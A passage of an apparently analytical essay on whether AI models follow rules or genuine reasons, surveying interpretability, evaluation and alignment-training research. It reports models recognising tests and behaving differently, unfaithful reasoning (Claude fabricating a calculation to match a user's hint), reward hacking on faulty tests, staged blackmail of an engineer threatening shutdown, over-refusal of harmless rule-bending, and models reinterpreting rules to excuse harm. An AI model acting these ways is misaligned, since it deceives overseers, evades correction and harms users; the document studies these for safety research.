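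The small models' results make that less impressive. Llama 3.1 8B captured 86.2 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its own discussions scored only 53.5 per cent against Gemini's 71.9. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know a good deal about morality. They may be right, but a facsimile would also be best at knowing which considerations usually come up. The checklist test barely separates strong models from weak ones, so it can't show that the strong ones have more than this knowledge.

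Cases in which the answer ought to change are more revealing. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes an experiment in which users ask for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules are absurd or unjust, while in other cases a refusal would be justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate either way. Grok, from xAI, mostly helped either way, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds of case apart. A model that refuses in both may be acting in accordance with a rule about respecting rules, but it isn't responding to what gives a rule its authority. Lazar attributes the problem to training rather than a lack of ability, and is optimistic about models' reasoning over single cases. He is more doubtful that their judgements fit together across many cases, and he distinguishes recognising a reason from acting on it. These tests mostly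 measure whether models recognise reasons.

### Theorems that nobody had proved

All of these tests ask models to do things that people can already do, so a critic can always suspect that a model has seen something similar. New mathematics removes most of that suspicion. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, settled a question that Paul Erdős and others had posed in the 1970s. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a program checks that each step follows from the previous ones. AI systems have since proved much more famous conjectures.

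Copying known answers can't explain a new proof, because there was no answer to copy. A machine like Block's could have produced the proof only if one of its programmers had found it first. The usual kind of solution hacking is also ruled out, because a model can guess that the answer to a problem is 12 without deriving it, but a proof is itself the derivation. So language models do more than repeat their training data.

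It is less clear what the proofs show about imitation. Engineers train such systems partly by reinforcement learning, with a proof checker supplying the reward, so a new theorem shows what a model can learn, but not what it can learn from demonstrations alone. A system may also try many steps and keep those the checker accepts. Mathematicians discard most of their ideas too, but they usually have some sense of why an approach should work, and a system could produce a valid proof without one. On Hills's account, we would want to know whether the system could explain the proof and adapt it to a related problem. Some systems clearly can do a lot of this.

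Triage has no program that checks decisions the way Lean checks proofs, so if a model sends the patient from the house fire to the waiting room, hospital staff discover the mistake only when the patient collapses.

### What a test of behaviour can settle

A well-chosen case can show that a model does not follow a particular rule. One walk-in patient with low oxygen is enough to show that the ambulance model does not go by oxygen, unless its answer was a random slip. Tests can also measure reliability. A model that made mistakes with 1 per cent of patients would get 300 randomly chosen patients right with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A perfect run of 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that a model's error rate is below 1 per cent.

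That holds only for patients drawn from the same population, and it gives little information about rare ones. If one patient in 10,000 has carbon monoxide poisoning, a random sample of 300 has about a 3 per cent chance of including even one. The hospital has to deliberately include such patients in the test, so somebody must think of them. Testers who relied on the finger sensor as much as the model did would leave them out or mark the wrong answer as right.

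No test of behaviour can distinguish between a model that bases its answers on the oxygen reading and one that looks up the same answers in a stored list.

Tests become much less informative if the model can recognise them. If a model is careful in tests and careless otherwise, every test result fits both the hypothesis that it is always careful and the hypothesis that it is careful only in tests. This is the same problem as in the quus example, with tests in place of numbers below 57. Further tests of the same recognisable kind would not change the odds between the two hypotheses. Training on test-like examples might be enough to produce this difference in behaviour, without any plotting by the model.

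There is evidence that models can tell tests from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models records of both. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. The problem is worst in tests of misconduct by AI agents, but it could affect any result above that relies on invented cases.

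The triage model sees only four entries per patient, so it could hardly distinguish an invented record from a real one. A language model that read the nurse's notes would have more information, and might detect that the test patients all had tidy symptoms and notes free of spelling mistakes. The hospital could mix altered copies of real notes into the day's work, without acting on the model's answers to them. If the model did worse on these than on the official test, the official score was too high.

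## Whether the rule can be found inside the model, and whether its stated reasons are the real ones

Engineers have to look inside a triage model to know whether it uses the oxygen reading or a stored list. Researchers have done some of their most detailed work of this kind on addition, which was also Kripke's example, and have found that different networks use quite different methods. They have also found that a language model's description of how it added did not match the method it had used.

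### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on sums modulo 113, which work like hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. 60 + 70 is 130, which is 17 more than a full turn, so the answer is 17. The researchers gave the network the correct answers for 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 61 comes after 60.

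The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on other sums, because it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network was adding. It places the numbers around a circle several times, with a different spacing each time. At what the researchers call frequency 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the previous one. The number 60 is 840/113 turns from the start, which is seven full turns plus 156.1 degrees. The number 70 is at 242.1 degrees. Adding the angles gives 398.2 degrees, or 38.2 degrees past a full turn, which is where 17 lies. Full turns don't change a position on the circle, so the network never has to subtract 113.

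The network has the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself, and combines them using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

(−0.914 × −0.468) − (0.405 × −0.884) ≈ 0.786

This is the cosine of 38.2 degrees, and a similar formula gives the sine. The network then compares the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer. Each answer's score is the cosine of the difference, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the rest. With only one frequency, some wrong answers come very close. The number 25 is eight steps from 17, and eight steps of 14/113 make 112/113 of a turn, so 25 scores almost 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five main frequencies:

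| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others, but it picks out 17 in the same way. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the others instead, it did slightly better than it had with nothing removed.

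So a network can learn a general method from correct answers alone. This one had more than 200,000 parameters, enough to store all 12,769 answers in a list, as Block's machine would. But the examples do not explain why it switched from memorising to the wave method. It already had the training sums right when the wave method began to form, and its penalty on them hardly changed as the new method took over. Weight decay, a part of training that keeps pushing the parameters towards zero, caused the switch, because the wave method needs smaller parameters than a memorised list. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised. The preference for a general method came from how the engineers trained the network, just as the engineer's odds of 4 to 1 in favour of oxygen came from outside the nurse's records.

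Other networks learn the same sums differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes an alternative called the "pizza" algorithm, and notes that one network can run several methods at once. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can be enough to change the method. Someone who thinks the inner process determines which rule a network follows need not conclude that these networks follow different rules, since a person who adds on paper and a person who uses an abacus are both adding.

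Researchers can also miss a method that a network does use. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found a jumble of frequencies, which suggested that networks multiply in a less intelligible way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of a network that multiplies modulo 113, shows that the jumble came from using a tool suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For instance, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, so 81 × 7 is 3¹², which is 2. Once the researchers sorted the numbers by exponent, they could see that the network was turning multiplication into addition.

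### Narrow heuristics or a general method

Language models learn arithmetic mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several of these models use what they called a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. Each of the important neurons responds to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and makes the answers that fit the pattern more probable. No single neuron produces the sum, but together they usually make the right answer the most probable one. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) also reports that a small Google model, Gemma-2-2b, had not learned a general rule for addition.

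Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give a more orderly picture of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. It does not move six places around a circle, even though it represents the months in one.

To show this, the researchers ran the model on "6 + 8 =" and copied part of its internal activity into its run on a different question about months. The model then tended to answer "February". When they copied activity from the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. They traced much of the computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in one layer. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all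 the other neurons in that part of the layer cut it only to 86 per cent.

The 28 neurons form groups that track where the sum falls in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) had already reported wave-like representations of numbers in language models. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gave less probability to the answer and more to the numbers next to it.

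A neuron that registers only whether a sum is even looks like one of Nikankin's heuristics. But the groups work together, like the hour and minute hands of a clock, and the model uses them for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. "Method" therefore describes them better than "bag", at least for small numbers. The two papers may disagree less about what the neurons do than about how much order an algorithm requires.

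Llama-3.1-8B got 82 per cent of the questions about months right when the interval was a year or less, and most of its mistakes came when the answer went past December. On questions such as which month comes twenty months after October, it often reached the correct sum (in this case 30) but then named the wrong month. An examiner who saw only its answer might conclude that it couldn't add. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it turns a sum into a month.

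### What Claude did and what it said it did

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of it out of "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used the copy to trace which features led to an answer, then checked the result by suppressing or activating those features in the original model.

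When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the paths give the right answer.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The same features as before had produced the answer, and the researchers found no sign of carrying. They suggest that Claude learned to add in one way and to describe adding in another, by imitating people's written explanations, which mention carrying.

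Claude's reply described its method poorly but gave a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 is 95. On Hills's list, being able to explain why an answer is right counts towards understanding, and Claude could do that. It could not report how it had reached the answer, but the list does not include that ability.

In another example, Claude used a worse method than the one it described. It was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but it had worked backwards from the user's answer (4 divided by 5 is 0.8). The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the number the user suggested, Claude changed its written working to reach the new number. When it was asked for the square root of 64, which it could calculate, it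 got 8 whatever number the user suggested.

### How often models admit to using a hint

The cosine problem is one example the researchers constructed. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how common such omissions are in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and R1, from DeepSeek, 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the omissions were not just a result of brevity.

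Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. A triage model would be doing the same if it wrote about oxygen while basing its decisions on the ambulance.

These results may exaggerate the problem, because a model can follow a hint like the professor's without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning reveals much more when a task is too hard to do without it, since the model then has to write out the important steps. This seems right, but fewer tasks now require written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier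 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Right definitions and wrong applications

A model can also state a rule correctly and then break it. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill a gap in such a poem, it chooses a word that does not rhyme, then correctly says that the word does not rhyme.

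The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example or edit one as instructed. They also misjudged whether something was an example about 28 per cent of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time.

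Mancoridis and colleagues explain that this matters for tests because a model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would. A teacher can check a student's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand it in only a few ways, and a student who defines it well can usually use it. A few good answers from a model are therefore much weaker evidence that it understands. Newer models may well do better than those in the study, which date from 2025 or earlier, but the point applies to any test that experts designed for people, including a nursing exam.

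In Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, following a rule requires the rule to play a part in what one does. GPT-4o could express the rule for ABAB, but the rule does not seem to have played much part in its choice of a word. Claude, by contrast, added 36 and 59 correctly but misdescribed how it had done so.

### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty per cent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left. The shoppers explained their choice by the knit or feel of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have made a difference.

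Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by naming a plausible cause, not by observing what went on in their minds. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who only read about an experiment tend to give the same explanations as the people who took part. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say something similar about Claude, which gave the explanation that a person reading the sum would have given.

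Experts' explanations can also differ from their actions. Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko reported in 1994 that people who had learned to operate a simulated crane described strategies that did not match what they did at the controls. This mismatch does not mean that the operators had no strategy. Engineers took up behavioural cloning partly because they hoped records of actions would capture skills that experts could not put into words.

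People's reports aren't always this inaccurate. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report fairly accurately on what they are attending to during a task, and go wrong mainly when they have to explain themselves afterwards. The stockings were also an unusual case because there was no good reason for any choice. A nurse who says "his oxygen was low" has a good reason available and quite likely used it.

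So a mismatch between what someone does and what they say about it shows that the explanation did not come from whatever produced the action. They may still have had a reason. In the addition example, Claude's answer depended on the two numbers in ways that made it right, and only its report was wrong. In the cosine example, Claude never did the calculation it described. Both explanations sound sensible, so a reader cannot tell the two cases apart from the explanations alone.

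### Testing a supposed reason by changing it

If someone has found the reason inside a model, they should be able to change it and predict what the model will do, including in cases they did not use to find it. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in texts with no plus sign, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude gave the year as 1998.

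This is good evidence that the feature is part of a general way of adding. If the model were using a stored list, changing one entry would change the answer to only one question, but changing this feature also altered the last digit of a date, as changing a digit in the sum would. Feucht and colleagues similarly set the internal sum for "four months after March" to 6 instead of 7, expecting June instead of July. These changes usually moved the model's answers in the predicted direction, although the researchers had to make them very strong.

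A medical example is closer to triage. Claude read about a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and had to choose one other symptom to ask about. It chose disturbed vision, a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition. Nobody had mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude's most likely choice became loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem instead. So its answer depended partly on a likely diagnosis, as a good doctor's would. In another case, Claude sensibly chose to ask a man with swollen ankles about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was weighing the possible diagnoses.

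A model can also have a good reason and a shortcut at the same time. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". But they found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Davidson's nurse, who knows that a patient has low oxygen and that he is the director's brother, might likewise act on both facts. In such a case it may be more useful to ask what the model would do if one of the two were missing, and wrong to look for a single reason.

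Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that common ways of studying networks, including causal ones, can produce convincing explanations of networks whose parameters are random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. For the triage model, the ambulance is an obvious alternative.

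### How much of this is feasible

The triage model is a small network that takes four entries per patient, so engineers could probably find out what it uses. Language models are much harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they saw only a small part of what Claude 3.5 Haiku was doing. That model is also much weaker than the best models of 2026.

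In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its effort from trying to explain networks completely toward work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved or monitoring its internal activity for problems that its written reasoning does not reveal. According to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, had made a similar change by December 2025. But some researchers have become more hopeful. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. That would help, but researchers would still have to find out how neurons combine to produce a decision.

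A hospital wouldn't need a complete explanation. If it used a language model to read the nurse's notes, its engineers could test whether a particular decision depended on the patient having been in a fire or only on the word "smoke". They could change the model's internal representation of one or the other and see whether the decision changed.

Models might eventually report such things themselves. In 2025 Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. In the main experiment, researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best models noticed and named the concept about a fifth of the time. This shows that some reports depend on what is happening inside the model, but a hospital could hardly rely on reports that miss about four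 cases in five.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe a piece of another model's internal activity in writing, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. This method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a plausible description could be wrong, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 was. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by other methods.

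## Whether teaching the reasons changes what a model learns

Engineers can also put reasons into the training data. The nurse could add a note to each of the 1,000 records, such as "oxygen 85 per cent, organs at risk, so urgent care", and the engineers could train a language model to write the note along with the decision. Although the note would only be more text to reproduce, learning to write it might affect which rule the model learns. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026, mostly by checking whether language models behaved well when behaving badly offered an advantage.

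### Good conduct with more or less reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in staged scenarios. In one, the model handles a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests on average.

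The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant facing very similar temptations and declining every time. The rate fell only to 15 per cent.

They then produced the examples again with an extra instruction telling the assistant to think carefully about its role, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. The researchers deleted this instruction before training, so Sonnet 4 was trained only on the situations and responses. The assistant still declined, but it spent more of each response on the ethics of the choice. Training on these examples cut the rate to about 3 per cent.

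The first set of examples also contained some ethical reasoning, so the comparison is with examples that contained more. In one example from the first set, the assistant says that sabotaging a rival system would compromise its integrity, but only after a long summary of the business situation.

The researchers got their best results from examples in which a user has a dilemma and Claude gives advice, even though these looked nothing like the test. In one, a security engineer at a power company wants to let automatic defences cut off more of the network without human approval. The company began requiring approval after an automatic response blacked out 47,000 customers, and Claude says the engineer should find out why that happened before loosening the rule. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of staged temptations, with misconduct at around 1 per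 cent in both cases. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of tests.

This result is the most encouraging for the view that reasons matter. A model that learned only "don't blackmail people in emails" would have gained little from a conversation about power cuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on staged temptations, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The ambulance model had a similar weakness.

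However, the quality of the responses changed along with the reasons. As a last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. The unrewritten responses presumably contained reasons too, since they were also advice about dilemmas and Claude had been told to follow the constitution when writing them. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice or just the clarity of the writing, and the experiment didn't separate these effects. Anthropic was also testing its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results.

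### Two lessons from the same cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, separate the reasons from the examples much more cleanly. They trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Cream cheese is cheaper and more American than Brie, so the preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all.

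Before the cheese training, the researchers put each copy through an extra stage they call model spec midtraining. A model spec is a document that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by support for America. They then generated many documents discussing each spec and trained one copy on each set.

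The two copies also differed on topics other than cheese. The first preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

By the odds calculation used for the nurse's records, each cheese preference multiplies the odds between affordability and America by 1, so no number of cheese examples could favor one over the other. The documents changed the starting odds. The cheese training must also have contributed something, because models that had read the documents without it showed the values less strongly.

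Li and colleagues then tested the method in situations that tempt a model to misbehave, like those in Anthropic's tests. Their spec explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models on documents about the spec, then on simple conversations in which an assistant followed it. The rate of misconduct fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48 and 14 per cent.

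A further comparison makes it less clear that the reasons were responsible. The researchers tested three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the values behind them, and one added enough detailed sub-rules to match the second in length. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the values did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to excuse a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20 per cent of the time with the rules alone, 12 per cent with sub-rules and 2 per cent with values. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. Explaining the values therefore seems to help, but some of the benefit comes from saying more about what the rules require.

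The documents also helped less as the number of example conversations grew. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B's misconduct fell close to zero whether or not it had also been trained on the documents. At that point the test could no longer distinguish the two methods, though a harder test might have. Even so, a developer with plenty of good examples might gain little from adding the documents.

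Other companies have had mixed results with related methods. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, including their reasons for not behaving badly, and a second model on documents about AIs that behave badly. The two models differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but after further training in mathematics and coding, they behaved about equally well in realistic conversations and tasks. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better.

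This result is consistent with the cheese experiment, because OpenAI used stories about fictional AIs rather than a description of the model itself. OpenAI also deliberately left out the later training on good conduct that Li and colleagues found necessary. The result suggests that reading about good reasons has little lasting effect unless the model is also trained to act on them.

Google DeepMind had more success with Gemini 3 Flash. Its researchers wrote documents describing the traits they wanted, then trained the model on conversations that displayed those traits. The conversations improved its behaviour on four tests very different from the training, and the documents helped on most of them. But an early attempt to teach one trait shows how a model can learn a behaviour without learning its purpose. The researchers wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification when a question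 was unclear. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked what 1 + 1 is.

### A rule with a reason that made no difference

The most direct evidence against teaching reasons comes from *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026). They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reason for the rules. Another told the model to follow them because they were in its constitution. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, support for America. For example, the model was to avoid helping anyone cause serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

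The models learned these justifications. Asked to explain a choice, the second cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking the rule against harm, but only when a harmful request was disguised as a mathematics problem. Before this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8 per cent of such requests. After 60 steps, it gave them to 82 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the models that had learned a constitution. By 120 steps, those models had caught up with the original. It made little difference which constitution they had learned.

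The constitutions did affect what the models wrote before answering. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models with constitutions wrote that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34 per cent for the original model. The model with a reason for its rules did so about as often as the others. Learning rules seems to have taught all three to reconcile their answers with the rules, and under pressure they did this by reinterpreting what the rules covered.

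This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that explanations make such excuses rarer. One difference is that Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for breaking the rules. A nurse who understands triage well might also start sending people to the wrong place if the hospital rewarded her for it long enough. Khursheed and colleagues also used only one small model, with one training run for each constitution.

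The reason is also different, because this constitution bases the rule on America's reputation and not on the injury to the victim, which is what makes the rule right. Avoiding harm for the sake of reputation is like Kant's merchant charging a child the honest price because it is good for business. The result is therefore good evidence that adding just any justification doesn't protect a rule, but weaker evidence about whether the right justification would. A fourth constitution that explained the rule by what happens to the people who get hurt would have been a useful comparison.

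### Honest answers and thoughts of cheating

If good reasoning can improve a model's conduct, bad reasoning might worsen it even when every answer is correct. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues found an example in 2025. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with tests its program had to pass, at least one of which was wrong. In one problem, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. An honest program returns 0 and fails that test, but the model could cheat by adding an exception that returns 20 for exactly those numbers.

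The experiment had four steps.

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this meant adding special exceptions. It cheated 28 per cent of the time.
2. They threw away every response that cheated, checking many by hand, and kept a set in which every program was honest.
3. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests and fine-tuned the model on the remaining problems and responses.
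4. They gave the trained model new problems of the same kind.

After training, the model cheated more often than before, although it had trained only on honest programs. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, cheating went down.

The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. Half of the responses mentioned the tests, about a third stated an intention to pass them, and a fifth noted that a test was wrong. In the example with the three numbers, the model considers adding an exception for the faulty test but decides to start with the correct logic and writes an honest program. Training on such responses taught the model to write honest programs, but it also taught it to think, unprompted, about getting round the tests, which sometimes ended in cheating on new problems.

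This is the same method that Kutasov and colleagues used, with the opposite instruction. Both groups generated responses under an instruction, kept only those with good conduct, and deleted the instruction before training. The reasoning left in the responses made the model behave better when the instruction had been to be ethical, and worse when it had been to pass the tests. The two experiments are fairly persuasive evidence that a model learns from the reasoning in a response as well as from the conduct.

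Azarbal and colleagues' evidence is limited. They used one kind of programming task and only 146 training examples, and they didn't train a model on the same honest programs with the reasoning removed. If that model had also cheated more, the cause would have been something in the programs, as with the number sequences that passed on a liking for owls. A purely hidden signal is unlikely, because such signals mostly pass between copies of the same model, and the examples also made other OpenAI models cheat more than ordinary training on honest programs did. But GPT-4.1, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less after the training. Examples of considering cheating and then deciding against it may encourage cheating in a model that rarely thinks about it but discourage it in a model that often cheats.

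A better-controlled experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) changed the apparent reason for an action while keeping the action the same. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming about 20 per cent of the time, saying for instance that AIs should enslave humans.

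In the control, the assistant's code was the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. The model trained on these examples gave hardly any malicious answers. The models seem to have learned something from the difference between helping a teacher who asks for flawed code and betraying a user who wants a working program.

Neither set stated the reason, so the model could only infer it from the request, much as the infants in the head-touch experiment may have inferred the adult's reason from the blanket. But the requests in the two sets were worded differently, so the model needn't have inferred anyone's motives. It may have learned to write insecure code only when a user asks for it, in which case there would be no reason to expect its behaviour to change elsewhere.

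### Reasoning text about the wrong problem

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the content of written reasoning didn't matter, although all the results above suggest that it does. The researchers trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some networks trained only on mazes and correct paths. Others also trained on the working of A*, a standard search program, which lists each square it considers, that square's distance from the start, and an estimate of its distance from the goal. A third group trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but each maze came with the working for a different one.

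| Training examples | Correct paths, familiar type of maze | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Paths with correct working | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Paths with swapped working | 83.3% | 11.7% |

Training on working from the wrong maze helped as much as training on working from the right one, and it helped a little more on the unfamiliar cave-like mazes. The networks trained on swapped working never produced valid working of their own. Those trained on correct working usually did, but on longer problems their correct paths came with valid working less often. On mazes that needed more searching than any in a training set of medium-length problems, only about half of the correct paths did.

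So a model can benefit from writing out steps that have nothing to do with its problem, possibly because writing anything gives the network more computation before it answers. The steps still had to be consistent. Networks trained on a mixture with a small share of swapped working did worse than those trained on all correct or all swapped working. The need for consistency may also explain why Dacheng Li and colleagues got poor results when they shuffled the steps of mathematical solutions, since shuffling breaks up the working, while swapping moves it intact to another problem.

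Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, planted realistic mistakes in worked solutions to school mathematics problems, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each mistake through the later steps. They then trained a model with a billion parameters to imitate the solutions. Accuracy fell from 43.6 per cent with correct solutions to 13.8 per cent when every solution was corrupt. These figures combine several versions of the experiment, some of which also had wrong final answers. Accuracy fell least when the reasoning was wrong but the final answer was right, and most when the reasoning was right but the answer was wrong.

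Reinforcement learning on correct answers then brought the models back to about 60 per cent, however bad the solutions they had imitated. A model that first imitated just eight short examples of false arithmetic in the right format, such as 655 + 115 = 26, did better, reaching 69.3 per cent after reinforcement learning. One that skipped imitation reached 35 per cent. Misra and colleagues conclude that imitation taught the model the form of a solution and reinforcement learning taught it to solve problems. Their evidence comes from one small model and one set of problems, but it fits the maze results.

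These findings show that a model's improvement after training on reasoning doesn't prove it learned the reasons. It may only have learned to write something before answering. One way to test this with the nurse's notes would be to attach each note to the wrong patient before training. If the model did just as well, it would not have been learning from the notes' content.

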